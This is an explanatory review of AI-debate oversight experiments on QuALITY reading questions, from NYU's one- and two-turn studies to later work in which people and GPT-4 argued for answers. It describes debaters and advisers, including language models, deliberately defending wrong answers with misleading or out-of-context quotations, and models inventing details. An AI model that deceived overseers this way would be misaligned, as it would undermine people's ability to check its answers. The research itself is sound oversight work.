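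To find out which questions were hard, Pang and colleagues gave five people 40 seconds each to skim or search the text, then five more seconds to choose an answer. These skimmers were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. About half of the questions count as hard because most of the skimmers got them wrong. Other people read the whole text with no time limit. In a final check on 367 questions, the majority answer of three new readers was right 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% on the hard questions.

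A question can be hard to answer by skimming even if it doesn't depend on the whole story. Readers also rated how much of the text each question required. For the hard questions, they chose "a sentence or two" about 19% of the time and a third of the text or more about 26% of the time. They usually thought a long paragraph or two was enough, although they often disagreed with one another. *L-Eval* (2023), a later set of tests for language models that reuses 20 of the stories, reports that extracting the right paragraphs is enough to answer most of QuALITY's questions. So a skimmer's main difficulty is often finding the right passage, and a well-chosen quotation can solve that without any argument.

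Parrish and colleagues worked from a draft of QuALITY and kept two of each question's four answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. A wrong answer qualified if at least three of the five skimmers had picked it, or if more than half of the people who read the whole text had named it as the best "distractor". About half of the wrong answers they used met both criteria. They dropped any question with no qualifying wrong answer.

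### The writers

The team hired 14 writers through the freelance marketplace Upwork, after a paid trial that 24 people completed. Each writer read a story and argued for one of the two answers to each question about it. An argument could be up to 500 characters long, or about 85 words, and came with one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each. About half of the answers each writer defended were wrong. The team didn't tell them which, but someone who had just read the story could usually tell.

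Writers earned $18 per story plus a bonus based on the choices of a separate group of judges, five for each question. For each judge who picked the answer a writer had defended, the writer received 10 cents if that answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong. If judges are right 70% of the time, an argument for a correct answer earns an average bonus of 35 cents and an argument for a wrong answer earns 75 cents. NYU kept these rates fixed, instead of varying the premium for successful lies as Irving had proposed.

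The team released 2,944 of the arguments, covering 1,472 questions on 112 texts, and hoped researchers would eventually use such data to train models that explain an answer and cite evidence for it.

One pair of arguments is about Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The question is what clearly showed his humbleness. The correct answer is that he didn't realize he would be a celebrity at a bar called the Kudos Room. The wrong answer is his quaint behavior at a banquet where he was given a gold watch.

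The writer defending the correct answer says that Si is awed by the bar and taken aback when a woman named Natalie recognizes him. In the snippets, Si recalls dreaming of such places while alone in his spacecraft, and is disconcerted when she notices his space pin. The other writer argues that Si has no interest in status symbols such as gold watches and wants only enough money for the necessities. The supporting snippets show that he chose to retire on a small income instead of making two or three more trips, and that he would have preferred "something a bit more tangible" to the watch.

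The argument for the wrong answer has obvious weaknesses. None of its snippets describes how Si behaved at the banquet, and wanting a more tangible reward than a watch isn't clearly humble. But the argument for the correct answer has a weakness too, because one of its snippets describes Si as "gratified" while Natalie is marveling at having met him. An opponent could have pointed out any of these weaknesses in a sentence, but in this experiment the judge had to notice them without help. The question also depends on what a character's behavior implies, and Barnes had found that debaters often couldn't explain why they read such implications into a text.

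### The judges

The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a short reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. They then started a timer and had 90 seconds with the story, followed by up to 30 seconds to choose an answer after everything else had disappeared from the screen. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for a correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right.

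What appeared with the story depended on the condition:

- **Passage only:** the story and nothing else.
- **Snippets:** the story and the snippets for both answers. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to that place in the story.
- **Arguments:** the story, the snippets and the two arguments.

Three judges answered each question in each condition. The judges rotated through the conditions, but no judge saw the same question in more than one condition. Comparing the first two conditions shows what the snippets added, and comparing the last two shows what the arguments added to the snippets.

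Judges in the arguments condition had a lot to read. Someone who takes 20 minutes to read 5,000 words reads about 375 words in 90 seconds. Two full-length arguments come to about 170 words, and the roughly five snippets per question could add another 210. A judge who read all of it carefully might have no time left for the story.

OpenAI had given up its plan to use Mechanical Turk partly because it worried about careless answers. To guard against them, Parrish and colleagues made about one question in ten an attention check. In the two conditions with snippets, these checks paired the wrong answer with material from a different question, which anyone paying attention could see was irrelevant. Judges who scored below 60% on the checks couldn't continue, but this excluded only 6.2% of judges. The median judge got 88.9% of the checks right, so most were evidently trying.

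### Snippets helped and arguments didn't

Judges were least accurate with only the passage and most accurate with only the snippets. Adding the arguments to the snippets did not raise accuracy. Parrish and colleagues also split the results by how the wrong answer had qualified for inclusion, and the conditions ranked in the same order in each group.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Passage only | Snippets | Snippets and arguments |
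|---|---|---|---|
| Skimmers and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Skimmers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half of the questions belong in the first row, so overall accuracy must have been roughly 65–69% with the passage only, 73–74% with snippets, and 70–71% with snippets and arguments. Snippets therefore raised accuracy by five to eight percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it by two or three.

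Parrish and colleagues report no significance test for that drop and reasonably conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. The released questions alone account for about 4,400 judgments per condition. With that many, chance could still produce a difference of one or two points, but it is very unlikely to have hidden a substantial benefit. The evidence that the arguments didn't help these judges is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

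On the questions in the first row, even the snippets raised judges' accuracy only from 68.0% to 73.3%. People who read the whole text get about 90% of QuALITY's questions right, so the snippets closed about a quarter of the gap.

The gap was also smaller than one would expect for questions labelled "hard". At most two of the five original skimmers had answered the questions in the first two rows correctly, yet NYU's judges got about 70% of them right without help. The judges had twice as long as the skimmers and only two answers to choose from, so they could have got half right by guessing. Some of the questions were probably also easier than the skimmers' results implied, because five answers are too few to measure difficulty precisely. Parrish and colleagues had expected judges with only the passage to struggle most with the wrong answers that tempted skimmers. They found the opposite and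 had no compelling explanation for it.

The arguments lowered accuracy most, by 4.6 points, on questions whose wrong answer had tempted only people who read the whole story. Parrish and colleagues thought it unlikely that skilled writers could make an especially good case for these answers, because judges did worse on these questions in all three conditions, and the gap was no larger with arguments than in the others. But the arguments are best compared with the snippets alone. Judges who saw only snippets did 1.7 points worse on these questions than on those whose wrong answer had tempted only skimmers, while judges who saw arguments did 3.5 points worse. The arguments may have misled people, but a difference this small could also be chance.

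### How judges used their time

The median judge took 69 seconds with only the passage, 54 seconds with snippets, and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. Snippets made judges faster and more accurate, as one would expect if they showed people where to look. Quotations seemed to help in the same way in the earlier tests by Perez and colleagues.

The arguments added only three seconds, enough time to read about a dozen words. Judges must have skipped or skimmed the arguments, or read them and spent less time on the snippets and the story, but it isn't possible to tell which from the times.

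Judges improved by only about four percentage points with practice, mostly after the first 20 questions, and by a similar amount in every condition. They found out after each answer whether they were right, but this feedback doesn't seem to have taught them to use the arguments better.

Judges who did well with only the passage also tended to do well with arguments (correlation 0.43). Parrish and colleagues suspected that these people were good at choosing words to search for. If so, limiting reading time doesn't reliably create an expertise gap. When Bowman and colleagues later gave five people five minutes per question on QuALITY, without help, one scored 89% and the other four averaged 49%. They left that person out of their results because someone who can already answer the questions can't stand in for a non-expert.

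### Whether more time would have helped

Parrish and colleagues tried different time limits with the smaller group of judges whose choices determined the writers' bonuses. These 55 people had passed a harder reading test and a trial run of the task. In the first round they had 60 seconds. Several said this wasn't long enough to read the arguments, so in the second round the limit was 90 seconds for half the questions. In the third round it was 90 seconds for half and 120 for the rest.

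The paper gives two somewhat different accounts of how the time limit affected accuracy. In the discussion, Parrish and colleagues write that the limit made virtually no difference, and that judges tended to be slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. In the appendix, they write that going from 60 to 90 seconds raised accuracy very slightly, and that the increase with longer limits was largest when judges had only the passage. Both accounts could be true if accuracy rose a little and then fell a little, but neither includes percentages. Both describe the effects as small, and they conclude in the appendix that reading time was probably not what limited judges who had the arguments.

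That conclusion holds only for the time limits Parrish and colleagues tested. Even 120 seconds is only a tenth of the time it takes to read a story, and they acknowledge that judges may have rushed as much with 120 seconds as with 60. The questions also changed from round to round while the writers and judges gained experience, so only the two halves of a single round can be compared cleanly.

The main judges' pay rewarded speed, so their median time of 57 seconds doesn't show that they had all the time they wanted. For example, a judge who spends 75 seconds on each question, including reading it, and is right 70% of the time earns 43 cents per question. In another 30 seconds, this judge could earn about 17 cents on other questions, so spending that time on the same question pays only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points. Parrish and colleagues had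 kept the base pay low and the bonus high to discourage guessing, but a judge who wanted to earn as much as possible still had good reason to answer quickly.

### Length, quantity and mistrust

The arguments had some influence on judges. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick the answer it supported than judges who saw only the passage. Each additional snippet made judges 4.2 points more likely to pick an answer when they also saw arguments, and 2.8 points when they didn't.

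An answer with three snippets would therefore gain about eight points over an answer with one when judges also saw arguments. Part of this may be sensible, since a writer with a good case can find more passages to quote. Favoring longer arguments is harder to defend, because arguments for correct and wrong answers were about equally long.

Parrish and colleagues also looked for words that might give a false argument away or make an argument persuasive, but found no clear pattern. The most common words were the same regardless of how many judges an argument had convinced, and most were typical of science fiction, such as "ship" and "planet".

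Afterwards, the team surveyed judges who had answered at least ten questions in every condition. Of the 91 who replied, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21 said they had mistrusted and ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers that the team couldn't classify.

Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, in both conditions that included snippets. Judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them. This makes it less likely that the arguments helped the judges who read them, with the average benefit diluted by mistrustful judges who ignored them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because judges decided for themselves whether to read the arguments. If people who were good at searching the story were also more likely to ignore the arguments,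 the comparison could hide a real benefit to everyone else.

Parrish and colleagues called mistrust a logical and perhaps desirable response, but they hadn't intended judges to ignore the arguments. They asked whether it was a mistake to give people misleading information from the start. They answered that question-answering models already mislead people, and that this may do more harm when nobody has warned them that an explanation could be false.

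Judges in a full debate should also be suspicious of both sides, but the exchange between the debaters is meant to help them decide which side to believe. NYU's judges could check the snippets against the story, but they had no exchange to read.

### Two arguments that never met

Parrish and colleagues suggested that one possible reason for the result was that the two arguments were independent, and neither pointed out flaws in the other. They wrote that the strength of debate might lie in counter-arguments that point out such flaws.

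The original case for debate rests on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but the writers in this experiment had no chance to refute each other. The writer defending the correct answer about Si didn't know what the other side would say about the gold watch, so couldn't tell the judge that the snippets left out his behavior at the banquet. The experiment tested whether people can tell a true case from a false one when they see the two side by side for a minute or so.

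Parrish and colleagues said their work was a case study of limited scope and not strong evidence against the broader usefulness of debate. They also found the time limit more artificial than they would have liked. Bowman thought single-turn debate would need an extremely careful judge, which the time limit didn't allow. He thought a longer exchange would probably be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence it. The group's next step was to let the two sides rebut each other's arguments and evidence.

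## NYU's second experiment: adding counter-arguments

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) kept the questions and arguments from the first experiment and hired new writers to rebut each side's arguments. They also gave judges more time and let them decline to answer. Judges still did no better with arguments than without them.

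### The second turn

The team again recruited writers through Upwork. It picked 15 of 32 applicants for a paid trial, and 14 completed it by writing 15 counter-arguments about one story. Two graders scored each counter-argument from 1 to 5 on how convincing it was, how useful its snippets were and how clearly it addressed the original argument. The team hired 10 writers according to the paper's main text but 12 according to an appendix, and the difference is not explained.

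Writers saw the whole story, the question, and both answers with their existing arguments and snippets. The team told them to rebut one of the two arguments instead of just making a new case for the other answer. They could also add snippets.

The writers earned $18 per story, plus a bonus for each judge who chose the answer they were defending. The bonus was 20 cents if that answer was correct and 75 cents if it was wrong. A writer defending a wrong answer also got the 75 cents if the judge abstained, so confusing a judge into abstaining paid as much as persuading them. This suits a test of debate, because OpenAI's dishonest debaters had often succeeded by making the argument confusing.

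The exchange was still far from a live debate because the original writers never replied to the rebuttals, neither rebuttal responded to the other, and judges couldn't ask questions.

### The alien ship

The paper's example, which the team chose at random, comes from *The Snare* (Smith, 1956), a science fiction story. Two couples exploring the Moon climb into an alien ship, which traps them and sets off for its makers' planet under the control of a machine. Kane, one of the passengers, realizes the machine needs to deliver them alive. He starts strangling another passenger and threatens to kill everyone unless the ship turns back, and the machine gives in.

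The question is what the alien ship's main concern is. The correct answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its master. The wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them, but there are no bounty hunters in the story.

In the original argument for the correct answer, the writer points this out and quotes the machine's fear that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. In the original argument for the wrong answer, the writer says that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters, and claims that Kane hints at this when he repeats the machine's remark about its masters and asks what it indicates. In the story, Kane is actually leading up to his theory that the machine has a conscience.

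The writer rebutting the bounty-hunter argument repeats that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the machine's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine" the passengers. The rebuttal is good, but it doesn't tell the judge what Kane meant.

The other writer calls the argument for the correct answer deceptive because it leaves out the masters' ill intent, and says the masters set a trap to capture these specific people. One supporting snippet, Kane's "The end of the line," is his comment on reaching a blank wall at the end of a corridor. The other compares the passengers to rabbits in a snare. It comes from Kane's account of how the aliens left the ship on the Moon thousands of years ago to find out what people would be like once they had spaceships, so the aliens can't have been after these four in particular.

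An honest debater could have explained this in a sentence or two but had no turn left. The second turn let each side expose misleading quotations from the first turn, but also introduce new ones that the other side could not answer. Judges could catch these by clicking on a snippet to see it in context. Searching the story for "bounty" would have been even quicker, so a judge with access to the text hardly needed a debate to answer this question.

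### Better judges with more time

This time the team hired its judges through Upwork instead of Mechanical Turk. Applicants had to write a paragraph on whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument, and a short persuasive story about their favorite fruit. The team rated 56 of the 144 applicants as strong and hired 32 of those 56, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors.

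All 32 took part in a pilot. They first read either the arguments and snippets or only the snippets, without access to the story, and gave a judgment with no time limit. They gave a second judgment after reading the counter-arguments and a third after up to five minutes with the story. The half who did best on the third judgment went on to the main experiment.

These 16 judges had taken a median of 73 seconds on the first judgment, 56 on the second and 117 on the third. Three-quarters of the first judgments had taken no more than 101 seconds, and three-quarters of the third no more than 195. Those two times add up to about five minutes, which the team set as the limit for each judgment in the main experiment.

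In the main experiment, judges had the story from the start. They gave one judgment after the original arguments and another after the counter-arguments, so they could spend up to ten minutes on a question, about half the time it takes to read a story. In the comparison condition, judges saw only the snippets in both rounds. The team left out a condition with no snippets because the first experiment had already shown that snippets help. (Michael and colleagues later wrote that judges in both experiments had 90 seconds, but this was true only of the first.)

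The extra time makes rushed reading a less likely explanation for the result. But choosing judges by how well they did with the story in front of them may have favored people who are good at finding things in a text. The team had suspected after the first experiment that such people do well with or without arguments, in which case the arguments would help them less.

### Paying judges to abstain

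Parrish and colleagues wanted to know whether judges could tell when they were too unsure to answer, because in some settings a wrong answer does much more damage than no answer. Bowman had also said that the group wanted failed debates to end in a draw rather than a mistake.

Judges answered by moving a slider with seven positions. The middle one meant abstaining, and there were three degrees of confidence on either side. Their bonus depended on where they left it:

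| Slider position | First incentives: right / wrong | Second incentives: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 15 cents either way | 20 cents either way |
| Slightly confident | +30 / −5 cents | +35 / −17 cents |
| Moderately confident | +45 / −30 cents | +40 / −33 cents |
| Completely confident | +60 / −60 cents | +45 / −55 cents |

If a judge has a probability p of being right, a slightly confident answer under the first incentives earns an average of 30p − 5(1 − p) cents, or 35p − 5. This is more than the 15 cents for abstaining when p is above 20/35, or about 57%. By the same method, moderate confidence pays best above 62.5% and complete confidence above about 67%. The paper rounds the first and last thresholds to 60% and 70%.

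The two middle confidence levels were therefore worth choosing only if how sure a judge was fell within a narrow range. A judge who was 70% sure and wanted to earn as much as possible should have moved the slider all the way, so a "completely confident" answer didn't necessarily mean the judge was nearly certain.

In the first two rounds, judges were more confident than the team had expected. The team had surveyed them after the pilot, and several of the 28 who replied said they avoided abstaining. Some didn't like to appear indecisive, and others thought their task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct.

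The team responded by changing the bonuses. Under the second incentives, a slightly confident answer earns an average of 52p − 17 cents, which beats the 20 cents for abstaining only if p is above about 71%. Complete confidence pays best above about 81%. (The paper gives 75% and 85%.)

These were small sums. A judge who was 65% sure could gain about 4 cents by answering under the first incentives and would lose about 3 cents under the second. But the team also told judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong, and that abstaining often wouldn't disqualify them. This message may have mattered as much as the money. Judges had also had more practice by the time the incentives changed, so the fairest comparisons are between judgments made under the same incentives.

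### No benefit from either turn

The last column below leaves out abstentions and gives the share of the remaining answers that were correct.

| Incentives | Judgment | What judges saw with the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| First | First | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
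| First | Second | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| First | Second | Snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Second | First | Snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Second | First | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Second | Second | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Second | Second | Snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

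Under the first incentives, judges who answered were right about 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. Under the second, they were right 82–83% of the time with or without arguments.

The counter-arguments made almost no difference. Under the first incentives, judges did about as well after reading them as before. Under the second, correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% and wrong answers stayed the same. But judges who saw only snippets improved nearly as much between their first and second judgments, from 63.3% to 66.7%, so most of the gain probably came from a second look at the question, and less than one percentage point from the counter-arguments.

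Arguments also did not help judges recognize when to abstain. Under the second set of incentives, judges gave a wrong answer about 13% of the time whether or not they had seen arguments, and those who had seen them abstained slightly more often.

The second incentives seem to have removed a disadvantage of the arguments. Averaged over the two judgments, judges with only snippets gave about 10 percentage points fewer correct answers than under the first incentives, and about 4 points fewer wrong ones. Judges with arguments also gave about 10 points fewer correct answers, but 7 points fewer wrong ones. If the questions were equally hard throughout, the answers that judges stopped giving had been right about 73% of the time without arguments and only 58% of the time with them. Perhaps the arguments had led judges to give wrong answers that they weren't sure of.

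The evidence for this is weak. Parrish and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the differences between conditions are large relative to how much they vary from judge to judge. The factors were whether judges saw arguments, whether the judgment was their first or second, and which incentives applied. With abstentions excluded, none of these significantly affected accuracy, alone or in combination. On the full seven-point scale, which also reflects confidence, only the incentives had a significant effect (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01).

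The analysis probably used data from about 13 of the 16 judges, because the 12 in that result is normally one less than the number of judges when every judge works under every condition. The paper doesn't report how many judgments they made. With so few judges, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Parrish and colleagues conclude that arguments were slightly harmful when judges had little reason to abstain, but acknowledge that the difference wasn't statistically significant. The first experiment had found a similar drop of two or three points, with no significance test to support it. Together, the results make a small harm a little more plausible, but neither comes close to establishing it.

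### Were the counter-arguments any good?

Poor writing could also have produced these results. To check, four of the researchers read four randomly chosen stories and rated all the arguments and counter-arguments about them from 1 to 10. Two people rated each one.

| Type of argument | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Original argument for the correct answer | 7.5 |
| Original argument for the wrong answer | 7.2 |
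| Counter-argument supporting the correct answer | 7.9 |
| Counter-argument supporting the wrong answer | 7.1 |

The two raters' scores differed by less than two points on average. They also found that 90% of the counter-arguments supporting correct answers, and 85% of those supporting wrong ones, clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. This mattered because the writers' bonuses depended only on which answer judges chose, so a writer might have ignored the opposing argument and just improved their own side's original case. The experiment would then have had no real second turn.

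The ratings make bad writing an unlikely explanation, but they are little guide to how useful the arguments were to a judge. The researchers scored each argument by whether they could think of a more convincing one for the same answer, so that writers wouldn't be penalized for having to defend a wrong answer. An unconvincing argument for a wrong answer could therefore score high if the researchers couldn't think of a better one. So could an argument for the right answer that added nothing to what the judge could already see in the snippets.

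A rebuttal could count as a response even if its quotations didn't support its claims. The one about the alien ship names a supposed fault in the opposing argument and quotes the story twice, but neither quotation supports the writer's claim about the masters' intentions.

### Questions of fact and questions of interpretation

While rating the arguments, the researchers noticed that the questions fell into two broad classes. On some, one answer was clearly right and the other false. Writers defending the right answer built their case around passages that stated the relevant facts, while those defending the wrong answer took facts out of context or lied. The researchers thought the dishonest side was at a strong disadvantage on these questions, as the theory of debate predicts.

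Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. The two sides seemed more evenly matched on these, and several raters thought the questions might be debatable. Both answers could be right, with one better or more complete than the other. Parrish and colleagues suspected that these questions made reading comprehension an especially difficult subject for debate.

If that's right, these questions aren't a fair test of whether lies are easier to refute than to tell. A writer who calls a story's mood "hopeful" when the official answer is "wistful" may not be saying anything false, in which case the opponent has no lie to expose.

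Interpretation is common in QuALITY. Pang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 500 questions by the reasoning they seemed to require, and 28% involved interpretation or symbolism, as did 30% of the hard ones. One question is how a character feels about the rest of a crew. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted the questions without reading the full texts. A question that requires interpretation isn't necessarily debatable, since a careful reader may have no doubt about how a character feels.

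Pang and colleagues dropped questions that most readers considered ambiguous or unanswerable. But readers only had to agree that one answer was the most correct, so a question could pass this check even if another answer was partly right. Michael and colleagues later selected questions more strictly, keeping only hard ones that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Even then, debaters rated the official answer as totally ambiguous or arguable about 10% of the time, and as probably or definitely wrong another 3%.

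Averaging over both classes of question could hide an effect of the arguments. If 30% of the questions called for interpretation, a gain of three percentage points on the factual ones would be cancelled out by a loss of seven points on the rest. Parrish and colleagues don't report judges' accuracy separately for the two classes, so their suspicion remains untested.

### The title and the conclusion

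The paper's title states that two-turn debate doesn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Its abstract goes further, suggesting that debate in general is "not a helpful format" for such questions. The conclusion is more cautious, saying that debate's advantages may not carry over to reading comprehension and that debate might still help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones.

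Bowman was even more cautious when he announced the result online. He called it a quick follow-up and said the group was still hopeful about debate in general, though not for these questions or with such tight limits on time and discussion. His description fits the evidence better than the abstract does, because the experiment tested only one written rebuttal per side, with judges who could look up the story themselves. It can't show what would happen in a longer exchange or with judges who had to rely on the debaters.

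Little evidence supports the hope for technical tasks. OpenAI had earlier chosen physics puzzles partly because they were technical, and its researchers came to think that judges would struggle with long technical arguments even under carefully designed rules.

In April, after the first experiment, Christiano strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, though they might have to get quite complicated. If they couldn't, he wrote, it would be a significant update about debate or about human reasoning. A single round of rebuttals was not enough to settle whether he was right. By the time Bowman announced the result, the group was already looking for other settings in which to test debate.

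## Later experiments that changed the conditions

The judges in NYU's 2022 experiments had a time limit and access to the story, and they couldn't question the people who wrote the arguments. Researchers have since changed each of those conditions. Most of the later experiments found some benefit from debate, but they also compared it with different alternatives, and several of the gains are less certain than they first appear.

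### Questioning an unreliable assistant

In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues, then working at Anthropic, let people ask for the help they wanted. Participants had five minutes to answer a QuALITY question, with the story on the screen and a chat window connected to a language model that had the whole text. Answering alone, the model chose the correct answer out of four 59.2% of the time. When the researchers had it reason step by step 20 times and kept the best-rated attempt, it reached 66.9%.

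Four people answered 100 questions with the model's help and then 100 different ones without it.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined by a vote weighted by confidence | 50.0% |
| The model alone | 59.2–66.9% |
| People with the model | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined by the same kind of vote | 86.0% |

Participants used the model mainly to find relevant passages in the story. They asked it for quotations, which they checked against the text, or searched the text for a distinctive term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun". They found it less useful for questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent details or rely on weak hints in the text.

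This experiment did not test debate. The model made mistakes, but nobody had told it to mislead people, whereas half of the NYU arguments defended a wrong answer. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which helped them see what strategies worked. Even so, when the combined vote showed the highest possible confidence, it was right only 88% of the time.

The same experiment included exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers school, university and professional subjects. People scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed these answers and found that people were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. A team working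 that way can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never catches a model error. People may also have had longer conversations simply because the questions were harder, and the reanalysis doesn't show that the same thing happened with the stories.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues ran another debate experiment in 2023 and changed most of the 2022 conditions at once. Judges could no longer see the story. The debaters were skilled, could respond to each other over several rounds, and could show judges passages that the software verified as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

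Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team and six were members of the research team. The researchers chose hard questions from QuALITY and left out any that readers thought could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. Since the stories were fiction, judges had almost no basis for choosing an answer at first. In 91% of debates, they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

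Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing the other's. The judge saw the statements only after both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs. The judge then commented, each debater replied in turn, and the cycle repeated. A turn could be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and everyone could see the judge's current probabilities.

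The judge's score was log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1 whichever answer is correct. Stopping immediately with 95% on one answer scores −0.07 if that answer is right and −4.32 if it is wrong, so judges do best by reporting their doubt honestly. The penalty for each extra round kept judges from continuing until they had seen most of the story. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. Everyone received hourly pay regardless of score, but leaderboards ranked participants by average score.

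For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, with a single adviser in place of the two debaters. The adviser could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge received as much material as in a debate. A reader later wondered why a dishonest adviser wouldn't refuse to answer, leaving the judge to guess and be wrong half the time. Julian Michael explained that judges knew which answer the adviser was defending, so an adviser who refused to talk would reveal their dishonesty.

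GPT-4 also took the debaters' and advisers' roles in some sessions. The judges were always people.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge correct | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Human debate was the most accurate condition and took the fewest rounds. The researchers estimated that flaws in the questions limited even a perfect judge to about 92.5% accuracy. Judges of human debates came within nine points of that after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story. But when they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time, and the scoring rule penalized those mistakes heavily. In the other three conditions, the average judge would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence at the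 start and stopping.

With GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and it often repeated quotations. It was also worse than people at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so in a consultancy, compared with 60% when a human did. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues therefore argue that consultancy gets worse as advisers become more skilled, while debate gets better. That is plausible, but it rests on comparing people with one model that differed from them in many ways besides skill.

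### Where the debates went wrong

The researchers read every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and listed the reasons, often more than one per session. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument but the judge missed it. Judges ended a quarter of the failed debates after a single round, before either side could answer the other, and another 8% immediately after changing their minds. Requiring one more round in such cases could prevent some of these mistakes.

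The most common problem in failed consultancies, found in 52% of them, was that the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence from a dishonest adviser, whereas in a debate the opponent could supply it.

The researchers asked judges only to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. They didn't use OpenAI's rule that a debater caught lying loses, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. Judges still usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie.

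### How strong was the result?

One reader who discussed the paper online thought academic incentives had led the researchers to present what was in effect a negative result as promising. The reader was skeptical of debate but had still expected a larger benefit. The reader also pointed out that there were four conditions and that only the comparison between human debate and human consultancy was reported as significant, with a p-value of 0.04.

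The statistical complaint is partly justified. With 24 errors in 154 debates and 25 in 96 consultancies, the data are compatible with a difference in error rates of anywhere from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. One more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised the p-value above 0.05. The calculation also treats the sessions as independent, although the same people took part in many of them and several questions often came from one story. The researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, when some of the participants had changed. They ran additional checks to allow for these differences, but a randomized comparison would have been more convincing.

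Michael replied that the result seemed positive to the researchers and that they would have said so if they thought otherwise. Some of them had already reported, in the titles of two papers, that debate didn't help. This answers the charge of spin well, but the difference between 84% and 74% is no more certain. Michael agreed that debate still needed tests with harder questions, stronger judges and stronger debaters.

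Another of the researchers argued that more careful judges could have avoided many of the errors in debates, but not the ones in consultancies. This researcher and Michael had together judged 36 human debates without a mistake, and they thought careful judges could reach at least 90% accuracy. But both had helped design the experiment and were unusually well prepared, and the headline accuracy depended partly on them. Without their 36 debates, it falls to about 80%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 74% for consultancy, which may include sessions they judged too.

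The 2023 experiment also had no condition in which judges saw quotations without arguments. In 2022, that comparison had shown that only the quotations helped. Two opposed debaters were probably more useful than one untrustworthy adviser, but the 2023 experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the debaters' arguments.

### Models as debaters, people as judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the stories from judges but replaced the human debaters with language models. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the most persuasive was chosen automatically. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. Software marked each quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those quotations.

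The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another. The test used 47 questions, each about a different story.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues got much better results with AI debaters than Michael and colleagues had with GPT-4 a few months earlier. They used a newer model, selected its arguments for persuasiveness, and had different judges and a different format, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. Their evidence that debate beats consultancy is also stronger, with a p-value of 0.001 in the version where people read a finished transcript.

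In half of the human conditions, the judge could question the debaters after each round. These questions made no difference to accuracy in debates. This surprised the researchers, who had expected questions to help judges steer a debate towards whatever they were unsure about. OpenAI's team had suspected the same.

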